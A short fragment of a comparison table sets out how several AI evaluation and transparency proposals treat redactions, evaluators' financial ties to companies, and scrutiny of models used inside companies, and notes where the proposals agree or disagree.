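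| Redactions | Allowed, to protect sensitive information | Only for critical interests in five areas | Accepted for intellectual property, as a limit on an ideal | Allowed, along with delays and less precise figures | Agreement that some are necessary, dispute over how many |
| Evaluators' ties to companies | Disclose financial relationships and impose waiting periods | Disclose and reduce conflicts of interest | Let scientists judge evaluators by their published evidence | Concerns developers' own disclosures | Agreement on disclosure, but Bak-Coleman disputes whether AEF-1 asks enough |
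| Models used inside the company | Auditors examine them | Evaluators examine the company's practices | Companies and investigators publish much more evidence | Developers publish summaries covering 15 items | Agreement that outsiders should check, dispute over how much the public sees |
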